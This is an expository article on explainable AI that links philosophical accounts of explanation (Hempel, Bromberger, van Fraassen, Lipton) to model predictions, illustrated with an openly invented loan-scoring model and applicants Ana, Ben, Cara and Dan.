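# Explanations as answers to "why" questions about machine-learning predictions

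## What it means to ask why a model made a prediction

People act on the predictions of machine-learning models, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, which animal a photograph shows, or how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make such predictions understandable to people. Some surveys of the field take their idea of an explanation from philosophy, where many writers since the 1960s have treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question. A why-question puts "why" in front of a yes-or-no question. For example, "Did the bank's model refuse Ana?" becomes "Why did the bank's model refuse Ana?" Someone who asks this assumes that the model refused her and wants to know the reason.

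A trained model is a function that takes in the values of some features (measured properties such as income or age) and returns an output. The field calls this output a prediction even where, as in lending, it works as a decision. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes how such a function comes about in supervised learning, which is machine learning from examples with known answers. A procedure produces the function, which nobody has written down in advance, by adjusting the model's parameters until its outputs are as close as possible to the right answers in the dataset. The developers then check the model on examples they held back.

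One small model will serve as the example from here on. It is invented, numbers and all, and a real lender's model would be far larger. Suppose that a bank has trained a model which scores each applicant like this:

score = income in thousands of pounds, minus 10 if there is a missed payment, plus 5 if there is a guarantor

The model approves applicants with a score of 30 or more and refuses those below that. Ana earns £32,000, has a missed payment on her file and has no guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not). Her score is 32 − 10 = 22, so the model refuses her.

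Ana gets a letter telling her that the model refused her. She now knows the output, but she cannot work out the reason from it, because many different functions would have given the same output. For example, a model that used only income and approved anyone with 35 or more would also have refused her, and her missed payment would not have affected that decision.

The bank holds the formula for its loan model, which is one line long and is more or less the reason for the prediction. With bigger models, holding the formula is not enough. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image-classification network, has about 50 million learned parameters and uses some 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. The paper notes that revealing all of a network's operations and parameters always gives a "perfectly complete" explanation,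 but hardly anyone could learn from such a list why the network mistook a husky for a wolf.

Secrecy can also make it harder to find out why a model made a prediction. Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, mention COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk that an offender will reoffend, whose biased results were harder to audit because the software was closed. They also grant that people can sometimes do without the reason, either because a mistake would do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works, as with machines that sort mail by postal code. Someone refused a loan has more need of a reason.

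### The model and the world

"Why did the model refuse Ana?" is easy to confuse with "Why do applicants like Ana default?" The formula and Ana's file show that the model refused her because a missed payment took ten points off a score that would otherwise have passed. Explaining why borrowers default requires facts about their lives, such as lost jobs or rising rents, that the formula cannot supply. Missed payments might go together with default in the bank's records only because irregular earnings lead to both, but the model would still deduct the ten points. The explanation of Ana's refusal would remain true even if missed payments turned out to have no bearing on default.

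Räz separates such questions by listing the parts of supervised learning: the system in the world, the dataset sampled from it, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes the function, and the procedure that trained the model. For any explanation, one can then name the part it is meant to explain and the parts it uses to do so. Someone who wants to understand the model is asking about the function, the model or the training, while someone who wants to use the model to understand the world is asking about the data or the system, with the model as part of the answer.

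The scheme also covers questions that fall between Ana's and an economist's. "Why does the model take off ten points for a missed payment, and not five?" is still about the model, but a good answer would have to draw on the old loans and the training procedure. Räz uses such cases to argue against the assumption that people affected by a decision have no use for a model's inner workings. Ana wants an explanation of an output, and the best one may well cite those workings.

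In practice, the confusion tends to come from the bank. A clerk who answers Ana with statistics on how often people with missed payments default is telling her why the bank thinks its policy is sensible. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, follows earlier authors in calling this a justification, which shows why a decision is good but need not describe how it was reached. Ana could accept all the statistics and still not know how the model used her file.

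### Explanation as deduction

The modern philosophical debate about explanation starts from *The Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948). It divides an explanation into an explanandum, the sentence that describes what one wants to explain, and an explanans, the sentences that account for it. The explanans contains general laws and, usually, statements of antecedent conditions, which are particular facts that hold before the event or at the same time. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, and the explanans must be true, be testable at least in principle, and contain at least one general law that the deduction needs. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, law. One of the paper's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops, because the glass warms and widens before the heat reaches the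 mercury. It then rises, because mercury expands more than glass does. Both the drop and the rise follow from the laws of heat conduction and expansion, together with the facts about the tube and the water.

The model's refusal of Ana fits the pattern closely. The formula with its threshold serves as the law, her three feature values are the antecedent conditions, and "The model refuses Ana" follows by arithmetic. The formula is not strictly a law, since it applies to only one program and the bank could change it tomorrow, but it has no exceptions while it is in use.

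Hempel and Oppenheim also say that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event. They mean a person's forecast, whereas a "prediction" in machine learning is the model's own output. Anyone with the formula and Ana's file could have forecast the refusal before the bank ran the model. "Because she missed a payment" does not meet this standard on its own, since an applicant with a missed payment and an income of 45 scores 35 and gets the loan. Similarly, they say that a burst tyre does not fully explain why a speeding car overturned, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright.

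Hempel and Oppenheim's account puts no constraint on the direction of explanation. The formula, Ana's income of 32 and the model's refusal together imply that her file shows a missed payment, because without one she would have scored at least 32. The premises are true, the deduction needs the formula, and all the facts hold at the same moment, which the account allows. Yet the refusal does not explain the missed payment. Counterexamples of this kind, among others, undermined the account. Räz reports that philosophers soon found it inadequate and that no successor has won general agreement. Miller adds that most researchers no longer accept it as an account of everyday explanation.

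### From Bromberger to machine learning

Hempel and Oppenheim began with the word "why" but focused on the argument that answers it, while Sylvain Bromberger's 1966 essay "Why-Questions" examined the question itself. In Miller's summary of Bromberger's account, a why-question consists of the word "why" followed by a yes-or-no question, and it has a presupposition, which is something it takes for granted. "Why did the model refuse Ana?" contains the question "Did the model refuse Ana?" and presupposes that it did. Bromberger also set out conditions that a correct answer must meet. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that the right answer depends on the context and on the alternatives the questioner has in mind.

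According to Temple's *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988), Hempel and Bromberger read "Why P?" as a question about P alone, while van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel read it as "Why P rather than Q?" Temple thought that the two readings, properly understood, are equivalent. Cross and Roelofsen (2013), in an encyclopedia article on questions, still present both theories, with Bromberger's as the formal approach and van Fraassen's as the pragmatic one.

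Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, brought this literature into explainable AI. He complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, so he surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He first circulated the survey in 2017, revised it in 2018, and published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019.

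Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The explanans is the answer, and the explanandum is what the question presupposes. In Ana's case, the explanandum is "The model refused Ana" and the explanans is whatever true thing comes after "because". This definition covers the explanation as a product, but Miller also counts the thinking that goes into finding causes and choosing among them, and the conversation in which one person passes the result to another. The conversation can fail even when the thinking is good, for example if a bank's clerk poorly communicates what its analyst found.

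"Why" can be ambiguous, and Miller uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Physics explains why planets are round, but their roundness has no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody needed them to roll. Both questions apply to "Why does the model take off ten points for a missed payment?" The model learned to do this from the loans it was trained on, which answers "how come?", and the bank wants fewer bad debts, which answers "what for?".

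Miller then sorts explanatory questions by the reasoning they require, adapting Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "Ladder of Causation". The last column below applies his scheme to the loan model.

| Question | Reasoning | What one does | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Associative | Work out which unobserved events could have occurred, given the observed ones | Knowing only that her income is 32 and that the model refused her, infer a missed payment |
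| How? | Interventionist | Simulate a change in the situation and see whether the event still happens | Add a guarantor: the score is 27 and the model still refuses |
| Why? | Counterfactual | Simulate alternative causes and see whether the event still happens | Remove the missed payment: the score is 32 and the model approves |

Miller ranks why-questions as the hardest because answering them requires undoing what happened and simulating an alternative. He classes "what if" questions under "how". For a model that anyone can rerun, the questions in the lower two rows are nearly the same, because both can be answered by editing one entry in Ana's file and recomputing the score. This works because the model is deterministic and the file contains everything it uses. The two kinds of question differ more when they are about the world. A bank can offer guarantors to next year's borrowers and count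 the defaults, but it cannot rerun the loan of a borrower who has already defaulted to see what would have happened with a guarantor.

The reference lists don't show a single line of descent from Hempel to the machine-learning surveys. Miller cites Dennett, James Overton, David Lewis and Peter Lipton for the definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question, then cites Bromberger on how such questions are built. His reference list includes a 1977 article by van Fraassen, but not van Fraassen's book. Gilpin and colleagues cite Bromberger directly, using his 1992 collected essays for the idea that a good explanation depends on the question, and they don't list Miller, Hempel or van Fraassen. They want a way to tell when an explanation is finished. Carvalho and colleagues quote Miller's definition but change "an answer" to "the answer", which is odd because they later favour fitting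 the answer to the audience. They also cite Gilpin and colleagues, but on other points.

So the definition of an explanation as an answer to a "why" question reached machine learning by at least two routes. None of these three surveys sets out Bromberger's conditions for a correct answer where it introduces the definition. Without some such conditions, "Because it was a Tuesday" would count as an explanation, since it is an answer to Ana's question in the ordinary sense. Räz, who traces the definition to Bromberger and van Fraassen, uses it only as a first approximation and notes that people also ask for explanations with "how".

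### Existing and potential predictions

Gilpin and colleagues loosely define interpretability as the science of comprehending "what a model did (or might have done)". This covers both existing predictions, which are outputs the model has produced for inputs it received, and potential predictions, which are outputs it would produce for inputs it has not received. Ana's refusal is an existing prediction. If she had a guarantor, her score would be 27 and the model would still refuse her, which is a potential prediction.

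Potential predictions are as definite as existing ones because the function already fixes them. The bank can turn any of them into an existing prediction by typing in the numbers. There are also far more of them. If we count incomes only in whole thousands from 0 to 100, and each applicant either has or lacks a missed payment and a guarantor, the loan model has 404 possible inputs, and Ana's file is one of them. An image classifier has more possible inputs than anyone could ever try.

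A potential prediction is still a fact about the model. If the model would refuse Ana even with a guarantor, it doesn't follow that she would fail to repay. We can also ask why the model would make that prediction: "Why would the model refuse Ana even if she had a guarantor?" This question has its own presupposition. Her missed payment is part of the answer, as before, but the answer must now also mention that she is eight points short and a guarantor is worth only five.

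## Bromberger's conditions for a correct answer, applied to a prediction

Bromberger limited his theory to why-questions in what he called normal form. These questions consist of "why" and a yes-or-no question, and they contain no parenthetical verbs, like the "think" in "Why do you think the model refused Ana?" A clerk could take that question as a request for the reason the model refused her or for the clerk's evidence that it did.

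Ana is unlikely to write in normal form. Her letter to the bank might say "How come you turned me down?" or "Please tell me the reason for your decision", and either can be rewritten as "Why did the model refuse Ana?" Bromberger called the yes-or-no question inside it, "Did the model refuse Ana?", the inner question, and the "yes" answer is the presupposition. The rewriting needs some care because Ana's "you" means the bank. If the model had approved her and an employee had overruled it, her question would be sound, but the one about the model would presuppose something false.

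When the presupposition is false, there is nothing to explain, and the right response is to reject the question. For example, "Why does the model refuse everyone with a missed payment?" should be rejected because the model approves those who earn enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Cross and Roelofsen call a reply that denies a presupposition a corrective answer, and they report that most theorists do not count it among a question's direct answers. The inner question can also have a presupposition. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. Similarly, neither "yes" nor "no" is a true answer to "Did the model refuse Ana's second application?" if she applied only once.

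People often ask about patterns they believe they have noticed in a model. The question "Why does the model mark down older applicants?" presupposes that it does, but the loan model does not use age as an input. It might still refuse pensioners more often because their incomes are lower, so a helpful correction would also mention income.

### Two kinds of ignorance

In an earlier essay, "An Approach to Explanation" (1962), Bromberger asked what someone lacks when they need an explanation and not just a piece of information. Wesley Salmon retells Bromberger's two examples in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989). Bromberger knew neither the height of Mount Kilimanjaro nor why tea kettles hum just before the water boils. He could, however, have listed every whole number of feet from 100 to 30,000, and the height of Kilimanjaro would have been among them. He also knew that the answer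 about the kettle must mention something that happens whenever water is about to boil and something that makes the air vibrate at a suitable frequency, but he could rule out every answer that came to mind.

Bromberger said that a person is in a p-predicament about a question if, on that person's own views, the question has a right answer, but every answer the person can think of meets a decisive objection. A person is in a b-predicament if the question has a right answer that the person cannot conceive of, remember or work out.

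A p-predicament depends on what the person believes, while a b-predicament depends on what the right answer is, so someone can be in either without the other. Suppose Ana has forgotten that she missed a payment. She rejects her age as the explanation because the bank's leaflet says the model doesn't use it, her income because a colleague on the same salary got a loan, and a missed payment because she believes she has always paid on time. She is in a p-predicament but not a b-predicament, because she thought of the right answer, the missed payment, before dismissing it. Another applicant, who wrongly feels sure that the model rejected him because of his surname, is not in a p-predicament. If a network's label for a photograph depended on a pattern of pixels for which nobody has a concept, everyone would be in a b-predicament about it, even people who are confident in a theory.

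These people need different help. The bank can get Ana out of her p-predicament by showing her the entry on her file, which removes her objection to the right answer. Someone in a b-predicament may have to learn a new concept first. Bromberger observed that nobody can be in a p-predicament about a yes-or-no question, or about a choice from a definite list, because they already know the possible answers. If Ana learns that the model reads only income, missed payments and guarantors, and asks which of them counted against her, she can no longer reject every possible answer and still believe that one is right.

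None of this determines which answer is correct. Bromberger conceded at the end of the 1962 essay that it "fails to make explicit the criteria that make correct explanations correct explanations". He supplied criteria four years later in "Why-Questions", which he reprinted with corrections in his 1992 collection *On What We Know We Don't Know*.

### Rules, exceptions and the four conditions

Bromberger's conditions are based on the idea that a why-question often concerns a departure from a general rule. "No sample of gas expands" and "All French nouns form their plural by adding *s*" are general rules in his sense, and both are false. An abnormic law adds to such a rule an "unless" clause that lists the exceptions. The completed statement must be true and lawlike, which roughly means that it is the kind of generalisation that could be a law rather than an accidental regularity.

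A special abnormic law distinguishes only two outcomes, one the negation of the other. Bromberger's law for gases is an example: no sample of gas expands unless

- its temperature stays constant while its pressure falls,
- its pressure stays constant while its temperature rises,
- its absolute temperature rises by a larger factor than its pressure, or
- its pressure falls by a larger factor than its absolute temperature.

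A general abnormic law distinguishes several outcomes, which Bromberger called its antonymic predicates, and specifies when each occurs. For example, French nouns add *s* in the plural unless they end in *al*, *eu*, *au*, *ou*, *x*, *z* or *s*. Those in *al* replace that ending with *aux*, those in *eu*, *au* or *ou* add *x*, and those in *x*, *z* or *s* add nothing. Some of these endings have exceptions, such as *bal* and *chou*.

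"Unless" here works in both directions. In symbols, a general rule and the special abnormic law that completes it look like this:

rule: for every x, if F(x), then E(x)

law: for every x, if F(x), then [not E(x) if and only if P₁(x) or P₂(x) or … or Pₙ(x)]

For the gases, F is "is a sample of gas", E is "does not expand", and the Ps are the four exceptions.

An answer to a why-question is correct, on Bromberger's account, if and only if it meets four conditions:

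1. There is an abnormic law, and the presupposition of the question ascribes to something one of the outcomes that the law distinguishes.
2. The answer belongs to a set of premises which, together with the law, form a deductive-nomological explanation of the presupposition (a deduction of it from laws and particular facts, all of them true).
3. If we remove the answer and put the false general rule in place of the law, the remaining premises lead by the same sort of deduction to a false conclusion, one that is incompatible with the presupposition.
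4. The general rule is as wide as possible. If we weaken its "if" part, no "unless" clause will turn the result into a true abnormic law.

Bromberger's example is "Why is the plural of *cheval* *chevaux*?" The first condition is met because the law of French plurals distinguishes the *aux* ending from the others. The second is met because the law implies that the plural is *chevaux*, given that *cheval* is a French noun and ends in *al*. For the third, we set aside the *al* ending and use the rule that all French nouns add *s*. Given that *cheval* is a French noun, this rule implies that its plural is *chevals*, which is false and incompatible with *chevaux*. So the correct answer is "Because *cheval* ends in *al*."

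"Because it is a French noun" is not the answer, since that fact is a premise of both deductions and can't explain why they differ. The fourth condition rules out reaching this answer from a wider rule, such as "All nouns form their plural by adding *s*", because completing that rule would require listing the exceptions in every language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Questions* makes the same point about gases. "Nothing expands" would need an exception for each type of thing that can expand, and Cross and Roelofsen think it plausible, though open to dispute, that no such list exists.

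Bromberger's conditions require a law but leave it out of the answer, which places him between two positions that Salmon describes. In Michael Scriven's example, a car radiator burst because the car stood outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F. Hempel thinks this answer leaves out a law about freezing water, which is acceptable only because everyone knows the law. Scriven considers the answer complete and would use the law to defend it if somebody doubted it. On Bromberger's conditions, the bank could answer Ana correctly without publishing its formula, although she would have to trust that the answer was correct.

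### Ana's refusal, step by step

The following extension of Bromberger's account to a prediction does not come from Gilpin and colleagues or Carvalho and colleagues. In the rules, "the sum" means income in thousands, plus five if there is a guarantor. Ana's sum is 32.

We can start from the general rule "The model refuses no applicant". The rule is false, since the model refused Ana, and this abnormic law completes it:

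The model refuses no applicant unless they have no missed payment and the sum is below 30, or they have a missed payment and the sum is below 40.

The law is the bank's formula in another form. A missed payment subtracts ten points, so an applicant who has missed one needs a sum of 40 instead of 30.

The first condition holds because the law distinguishes refusal from its absence, and "The model refused Ana" ascribes refusal to her. The second holds because the law implies that the model refuses Ana, given that she is an applicant, she has a missed payment and her sum is 32. To check the third, we remove the missed payment and the sum and return to the general rule that the model refuses no applicant. Since Ana is an applicant, this rule falsely implies that the model does not refuse her, so the third condition holds too. The answer is therefore "Because she has a missed payment and her sum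 is 32."

The correct answer includes both halves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cross and Roelofsen describe it as a full specification of the special circumstances that triggered the outcome, and a missed payment alone does not trigger a refusal for an applicant with a sum of 45. But the answer includes more than it needs to, because the sum of 32 reflects Ana's lack of a guarantor. A sufficient reason (the smallest set of feature values that fixes the prediction) would leave that out, since the model would refuse her even with a guarantor.

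The fourth condition matters when someone starts from a narrower rule. "The model refuses no applicant with an income of 30 or more" has its own true completion, and so do other rules that include part of Ana's situation in the "if" part.

| General rule | What completes it | Answer for Ana | Fourth condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses no applicant | unless there is no missed payment and the sum is below 30, or there is one and the sum is below 40 | A missed payment and a sum of 32 | Met, if the rules range over applicants only |
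| The model refuses no applicant with an income of 30 or more | unless there is a missed payment and the sum is below 40 | A missed payment and a sum of 32 | Not met |
| The model refuses no applicant with a sum of at least 30 but below 40 | unless there is a missed payment | A missed payment | Not met |
| The model refuses no applicant with a missed payment | unless the sum is below 40 | A sum of 32 | Not met |

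The last three rules fail for the same reason. Dropping the extra requirement leaves "The model refuses no applicant", which we have just completed. For the rule about incomes of 30 or more, the failure makes no difference to the answer. Because the two rules below it fail, neither "Because she has a missed payment" nor "Because her sum is 32" counts as the whole correct answer. The missed payment by itself suits a question with a built-in contrast, such as why the model refused Ana and not her colleague on the same salary, though many people would accept it here too.

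Bromberger's 1966 wording of the fourth condition covered removing one of the requirements in the "if" part. The 1992 wording covers any weakening of that part. The difference matters if the bank coins the term "standard applicant" for an applicant with an income of 30 or more. "The model refuses no standard applicant" has only one requirement to remove, but it is still too narrow under the 1992 wording.

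The top row of the table also needs its proviso. Things other than gases expand, so we cannot complete "Nothing expands" just by adding "it is a gas" to each exception. But the loan model refuses only applicants, so we can truthfully complete "The model refuses nothing" with "unless it is an applicant with a missed payment and a sum below 40", and so on for the other exceptions. Read strictly, the fourth condition would then add "Ana is an applicant" to the answer. We can avoid this by restricting the rules to applicants from the start, though the addition would do little harm, since Ana knows that she applied.

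Bromberger's account also allows more than one correct answer, because more than one abnormic law can complete the same rule. "The model refuses no applicant unless the score is below 30" is also true, and it gives the answer "Because her score is 22." That answer meets all four conditions but is nearly useless to Ana, who could have guessed from the refusal that her score was too low.

### What a trained model changes

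Like the rule for French plurals, which Bromberger used as an example, a trained model's rule applies to cases not yet seen, even though neither is a law of nature. The rule for nouns ending in *-al* covers a noun that entered the language last week, and the loan formula determines the output for a file that nobody has submitted.

The answer needs to specify a date or a version of the model. Suppose the bank retrains the model in June, and the new version deducts five points for a missed payment instead of ten. An applicant with a missed payment and a sum of 36 scores 26 in May and 31 in June. "Because of a missed payment and a sum of 36" correctly explains the refusal in May, but the bank would not refuse the same applicant in June.

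Abnormic laws are harder to state for large networks. The loan model's exceptions fit on one line, but a law that completes "The network labels no photograph 'wolf'" would need an "unless" clause covering every arrangement of pixels that produces the label. A shorter clause, "unless the network computes its highest score for 'wolf'", is no more informative than telling Ana that she scored 22.

An engineer can look for a manageable rule about a smaller class of pictures, for example "The network labels no husky 'wolf' unless there is snow behind it". But the fourth condition disqualifies this rule, because the network's function fixes a label for every picture, and so the wider rule about all photographs has a completion in principle. If we take the condition literally, it excludes almost every explanation of a network that a person could use. A workable version would forbid a narrow rule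 only where someone can state the completion of a wider one. Under that version, though, a correct answer could stop being correct when somebody finds a broader rule, even though the network has not changed.

The logician Andrzej Wiśniewski adapted Bromberger's account for people who do not yet have the law. He uses abnormic hypotheses, which have the form of abnormic laws but may be false. Given a hypothesis and some background knowledge, a why-question has a set of possible correct answers, and he describes how to search them. The search starts with a hypothesis that completes the rule and includes the surprising outcome. If only one exception leads to that outcome, the answer follows immediately, as it does for *chevaux*, because only nouns ending in *al* take *aux*. If several exceptions lead to it, the hypothesis implies that at least one applies, and the person searching asks about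 each in turn. A justified "yes" ends the search and gives the hypothesis some support. If every answer is "no", the hypothesis needs revising.

Suppose an outside auditor has the applicants' files and the model's decisions but not its formula. She conjectures that the model refuses no applicant unless income is below 30, or there is a missed payment and income is below 35. Ana, whom the model refused, has an income of 32, so she doesn't meet the first condition. She does meet the second because she has a missed payment, so the auditor's search ends with the missed payment and the income of 32. The model also refused Ben, who has an income of 38, a missed payment and no guarantor. He meets neither condition, so the hypothesis is false and the auditor must revise it, even though it led her to a sound answer about Ana.

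Wiśniewski's procedure avoids p-predicaments by replacing a why-question with yes-or-no questions, which can't leave anyone in one. It doesn't help with a b-predicament, because nobody can ask about the right answer until it appears in a hypothesis.

### The flagpole and Teller's objections

Bromberger wanted his conditions to rule out backwards explanations, some of which Hempel and Oppenheim's account had allowed. Clark Glymour, in *Two Flagpoles are More Paradoxical than One* (1978), credits him with the standard example. The height of a flagpole, together with the laws of optics and the position of the sun, explains the length of its shadow. One can also deduce the height from the shadow's length, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. Van Fraassen gives another example in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image*. Each chemical element has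 a characteristic atomic structure and spectrum of light, and the structure explains the spectrum but not the reverse.

In "Why-Questions", Bromberger described a straight, upright pole 40 feet high, with a taut 50-foot wire running from its top to a point on the ground 30 feet from its base. The pole's height follows from the wire's length and the distance by Pythagoras' theorem (50² − 30² = 40²), but "Because there is a 50-foot wire stretched from its top to that point" is a bad answer to "Why is the pole 40 feet high?" Bromberger argued that his conditions exclude it. The answer would need an abnormic law that no straight, upright pole is 40 feet high unless it has such a wire. There is no such law, because plenty of 40-foot poles have no wire, and adding further exceptions to the "unless" clause would not produce one.

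Deducing Ana's missed payment backwards from her refusal is the loan model's version of the flagpole case. The refusal would explain the missed payment only if there were a law that no applicant has a missed payment unless the model refuses them despite a sum of 30 or more. There is no such law, because the model approves some applicants who have a missed payment, so Bromberger's treatment of the wire works here too.

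Paul Teller replied in *On why-questions* (1974) that other answers, just as bad, still meet Bromberger's conditions. In his best-known case, as Cross and Roelofsen describe it, someone says that the pole is 40 feet high because, if a 50-foot wire were stretched tight from its top to the ground, it would touch the ground 30 feet from the base. This answer doesn't require an actual wire, so poles without one are no longer counterexamples. A straight, upright pole is 40 feet high if and only if it has this disposition. Teller concluded that Bromberger must accept the answer. He also found a general method for turning counterexamples to Hempel's account into counterexamples to Bromberger's. The method relies on the fact that certain logically equivalent rewritings of an abnormic law must count as abnormic laws too.

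The same problem arises with the loan model. No applicant has a missed payment unless the model would refuse their file with the sum set to 32. This holds for every possible applicant, because at 32 the missed payment decides the outcome. Bromberger's conditions therefore count it as correct to say that Ana has a missed payment because the model would refuse her at 32, which is backwards. They also accept a bad answer to her original question. The model is deterministic, so it refuses no applicant unless it would refuse the same file if the bank ran it again tomorrow. "Because it would refuse her again tomorrow" therefore meets the conditions, but it doesn't explain why the model refused her.

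A more practical problem is that the conditions can admit an answer that cites a mere correlate of the model's reason. Suppose the bank's clerks put a red sticker on the paper folder of every applicant with a missed payment, and on no others. If we replace "missed payment" with "red sticker" in the abnormic law, the result is true of every applicant, and "Because her folder has a red sticker and her sum is 32" becomes a correct answer. It is hard to reject the sticker rule as not lawlike, because we have already accepted the rule of a program that the bank could change tomorrow, and the clerks' practice may well last longer.

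We can fix this problem directly for a model, unlike for a flagpole, because we know which values the function takes in and that it computes the output from them. Peeling off the sticker leaves Ana's score at 22, but deleting the missed payment from her file raises it to 32. So we can add to Bromberger's conditions that the exceptions must mention only the model's inputs. This rules out the answer about the sticker, as well as the answers about what the model would do tomorrow or at a sum of 32.

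A correlate can also be one of the model's own inputs. Suppose that, among the bank's past applicants, those with a missed payment were exactly those without a guarantor. Every past decision would then fit the law that the model refuses no applicant unless there is a guarantor and the sum is below 30, or there is no guarantor and the sum is below 40. According to this law, the model refused Ana because she has no guarantor and her sum is 32. The law is wrong, because an applicant with an income of 32, no guarantor and no missed payment would score 32 and get the loan, but the bank's files would contain no such applicant. The abnormic law must therefore hold for all 404 possible inputs, not only those in the bank's files. Nobody can run a network on every possible picture, so the engineer with the theory about snow has to choose pictures that separate the two features, such as huskies on grass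 and other dogs in snow.

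## Choosing what the prediction is contrasted with

Someone who asks why something happened usually has an alternative in mind but often doesn't state it. In *Contrastive explanation*, Miller (2021) retells Alan Garfinkel's example of the bank robber Willie Sutton. A journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton is said to have replied, "That's where the money is." The journalist wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

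Ana's question, "Why did the model refuse me?", can be misunderstood in the same way. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treated the contrasting alternative as part of the question. He thought Bromberger had overlooked the unspoken "rather than" in why-questions and had invented abnormic laws to make up for it.

### The three parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen represents a why-question as a triple:

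Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

- P is the topic, the statement that the questioner wants explained. Bromberger called it the presupposition.
- X is the contrast class, a set of statements made up of the topic and its alternatives.
- R is the relevance relation, which settles what sort of reason the questioner wants.

His example is a warped conductor in a power station. An engineer who asks why it warped may want to know why this conductor warped when another didn't, or why it warped rather than keeping its shape. She may want the events that led up to the warping, such as somebody's mistake with a switch. If she already knows those, she may want the standing conditions that let them have this effect, such as a strong magnetic field.

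In Ana's case the topic is "The model refused Ana". The relevance relation might pick out the entries on her file and how the formula uses them, the old loans from which the model learned to take off ten points, or the bank's aims in using the model.

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic and X is the contrast class. It is true if P and A are true, every other member of X is false, and A bears the relation R to P and X. On this account, "because" only signals that A is the sort of reason the questioner asked for. If somebody asks van Fraassen why he got up at seven and wants to know what led to it, he can say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If they want his motive, it is still true that the clatter woke him, but he wouldn't put "because" in front of it.

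A why-question therefore presupposes that

1. its topic is true,
2. nothing else in its contrast class is true, and
3. at least one true statement bears the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class.

Van Fraassen says a question "arises" among a group of people when what they accept implies its first two presuppositions and doesn't rule out the third. The presuppositions don't have to be true. Suppose Ana believes the model approved her sister, when in fact it refused her sister and an employee overruled it. "Why me and not my sister?" arises for Ana, although its second presupposition is false.

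The third presupposition can fail when chance affects the decision. Suppose the bank randomly picks one in twenty of the applicants its model would refuse and lends to them to see whether they repay. If two such applicants have identical files and only one gets a loan, nothing in the files explains why that applicant got it rather than the other.

Van Fraassen also used the relevance relation to deal with the flagpole and its shadow. In his story, a guest complains about the long shadow of a tower, and his host explains it by the tower's height. The housemaid tells the guest that the host made the tower that high so that its shadow would reach the terrace where the host had once declared his love. If she is right, the shadow explains the height, because the guest is now asking about a purpose. Similarly, the threshold of 30 helps to explain why the model refused Ana, but if someone asks why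 the threshold is 30, a manager might truthfully answer that the bank wanted to turn down applicants like her.

### Ana, Ben and Cara

Three other applicants got loans. Ben is Ana's colleague on the same salary, and is not the Ben in the auditor's files.

| Applicant | Income (£000) | Missed payment | Guarantor | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 32 | Yes | No | 22 | Refused |
| Ben | 32 | No | No | 32 | Approved |
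| Cara | 41 | Yes | No | 31 | Approved |
| Dan | 36 | Yes | Yes | 31 | Approved |

The answer to "Why did the model refuse Ana and not Ben?" is that Ana has a missed payment and Ben doesn't. Cara has a missed payment too, so the answer to "Why did the model refuse Ana and not Cara?" is the difference in their incomes. Cara's income of 41 keeps her above the threshold after the deduction, and Ana's income of 32 doesn't. Each answer is one half of the single answer that Bromberger's conditions gave, which combined a missed payment with an income of 32.

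The philosopher Peter Lipton formulated the principle behind such answers as the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Ana's missed payment is a cause of her refusal, and nothing in Ben's file corresponds to it. Lipton pointed out that a person can meet this condition without knowing all the causes. A clerk who has both files but not the formula can answer the question about Ben if she knows that the model is deterministic and uses three features, because the files differ in only one of them.

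Dan's file differs from Ana's in two ways, since he earns 4 more and has a guarantor. Ana would score 26 with his income and 27 with a guarantor, so neither difference would have been enough by itself. With both she would score 31, so the answer has to mention both.

Lipton thought that a contrastive question makes sense only if the two histories are mostly alike, so that the differences stand out. Comparing Ana with a millionaire who has a guarantor and a clean record would produce a list of differences without showing which ones mattered. Elliott Sober also required a common cause that makes the fact more likely than the foil (the alternative). His example of a question that fails this test was "Why is Kodály a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian?" The equivalent mistake with a model is to name a foil that it cannot output. If Ana asks why the model refused her rather than offering a smaller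 loan, the bank should tell her that the model can only approve or refuse.

Van Fraassen judges an answer in three ways. The first is how likely it is to be true, given what the people in the conversation accept.

The second is how far the answer favours the topic over the alternatives. To judge this, we have to set aside our knowledge that the topic is true and anything else that already settles the matter. For Ana and Ben, we might keep the formula, their incomes and their lack of guarantors, and leave out their payment records. Adding "Ana has a missed payment and Ben doesn't" then implies that the model refuses her and approves him, so this answer scores as high as possible. An answer that doesn't imply the topic can still do well if it makes the topic more probable relative to the alternatives, even if the topic's own probability falls. In van Fraassen's example, ten outcomes start with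 a probability of 0.099 each, and the answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 and its rivals' probabilities to almost nothing.

The third way is to compare the answer with others. A rival may be more probable, may favour the topic more, or may screen the answer off, meaning that once we know the rival, the answer doesn't change the topic's probability. Van Fraassen gives the example of a university that admitted women at a lower rate than men because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more applicants. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. "Janet is a woman" seems to explain her rejection, but once we learn that she applied to history, her being a woman no longer helps explain it.

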